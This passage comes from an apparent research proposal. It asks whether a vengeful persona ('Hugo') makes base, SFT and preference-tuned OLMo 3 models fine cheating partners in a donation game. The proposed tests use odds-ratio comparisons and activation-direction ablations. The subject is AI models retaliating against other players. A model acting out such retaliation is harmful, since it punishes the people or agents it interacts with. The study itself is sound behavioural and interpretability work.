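| Preference-tuned model without a persona | Fines cheaters less than the base model does | Could fine more or less |
| The persona's effect on the odds of fining a cheater | Similar at all three stages | Small in the base model and larger after SFT or preference tuning |
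| Response to the price of a fine and the size of the offence | Matches the base model's | Depends on how the prompt describes the character |
| Character with the invented rule | Harder to produce than revenge | About as easy to produce as revenge |
| Blocking the base model's route to retaliation | Vengeful character mostly stops fining cheaters | Vengeful character mostly keeps fining cheaters |

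To compare odds using the earlier percentages, suppose the persona raises the tuned model's rate of fining cheaters from 17% to 72%. If it also raises the base model's rate from 60% to 95%, it multiplies the odds by about 13 in both models, and post-training has added nothing to its effect. If it raises the base model's rate only from 60% to 65%, it multiplies the odds there by about 1.2, and nearly all of its effect on the tuned model comes from post-training. Testing the SFT checkpoint would then show whether that effect appeared before or after that checkpoint.

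A large persona effect in the base model wouldn't be enough to show a latent tendency to retaliate, because a base model can also continue a story about a vengeful person without having that tendency. Its behaviour without a persona therefore matters too. If it fines cheaters and cooperators equally often until the prompt describes Hugo, it has learned about revenge but has no tendency to retaliate for the persona to release.

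If the model obeys the invented rule, that wouldn't rule out release either, since a model might have a latent tendency and also be able to play a part. But following a description would then be enough to explain Hugo's fines, so evidence for release would have to come from details that the description leaves out, such as how the fines change with their price.

To test the internal route, researchers could measure how the base model's activity changes on average when a partner cheats instead of cooperating, with no persona in the prompt. They would first confirm that blocking the direction of this change reduces the base model's fines, then block it in the tuned model while it plays Hugo. Blocking a random direction should have little effect, and the tuned model should still be able to play a saint with the original direction blocked. If either check fails, the intervention may just have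 damaged the model's ability to play characters.

A single direction may not capture everything a persona does. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) found that in small tuned models, the effects of a persona and a task on the next word roughly add together. But inserting the predicted combination into a prompt without the persona reproduced only a small part of the persona's effect, because the rest was spread across the model's memory of the prompt. If blocking one direction does not stop Hugo, researchers would have to check for other routes that the base model also uses before concluding that the tuned model is acting.

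OLMo 3 would be a practical model to start with, because its base, SFT and DPO checkpoints are public and Moskvoretskii and colleagues have shown that their method works on them. The base model hardly ever cooperated in *Coopshift*'s donation game, so a separate option to fine the other player would reveal retaliation better than withdrawn cooperation.
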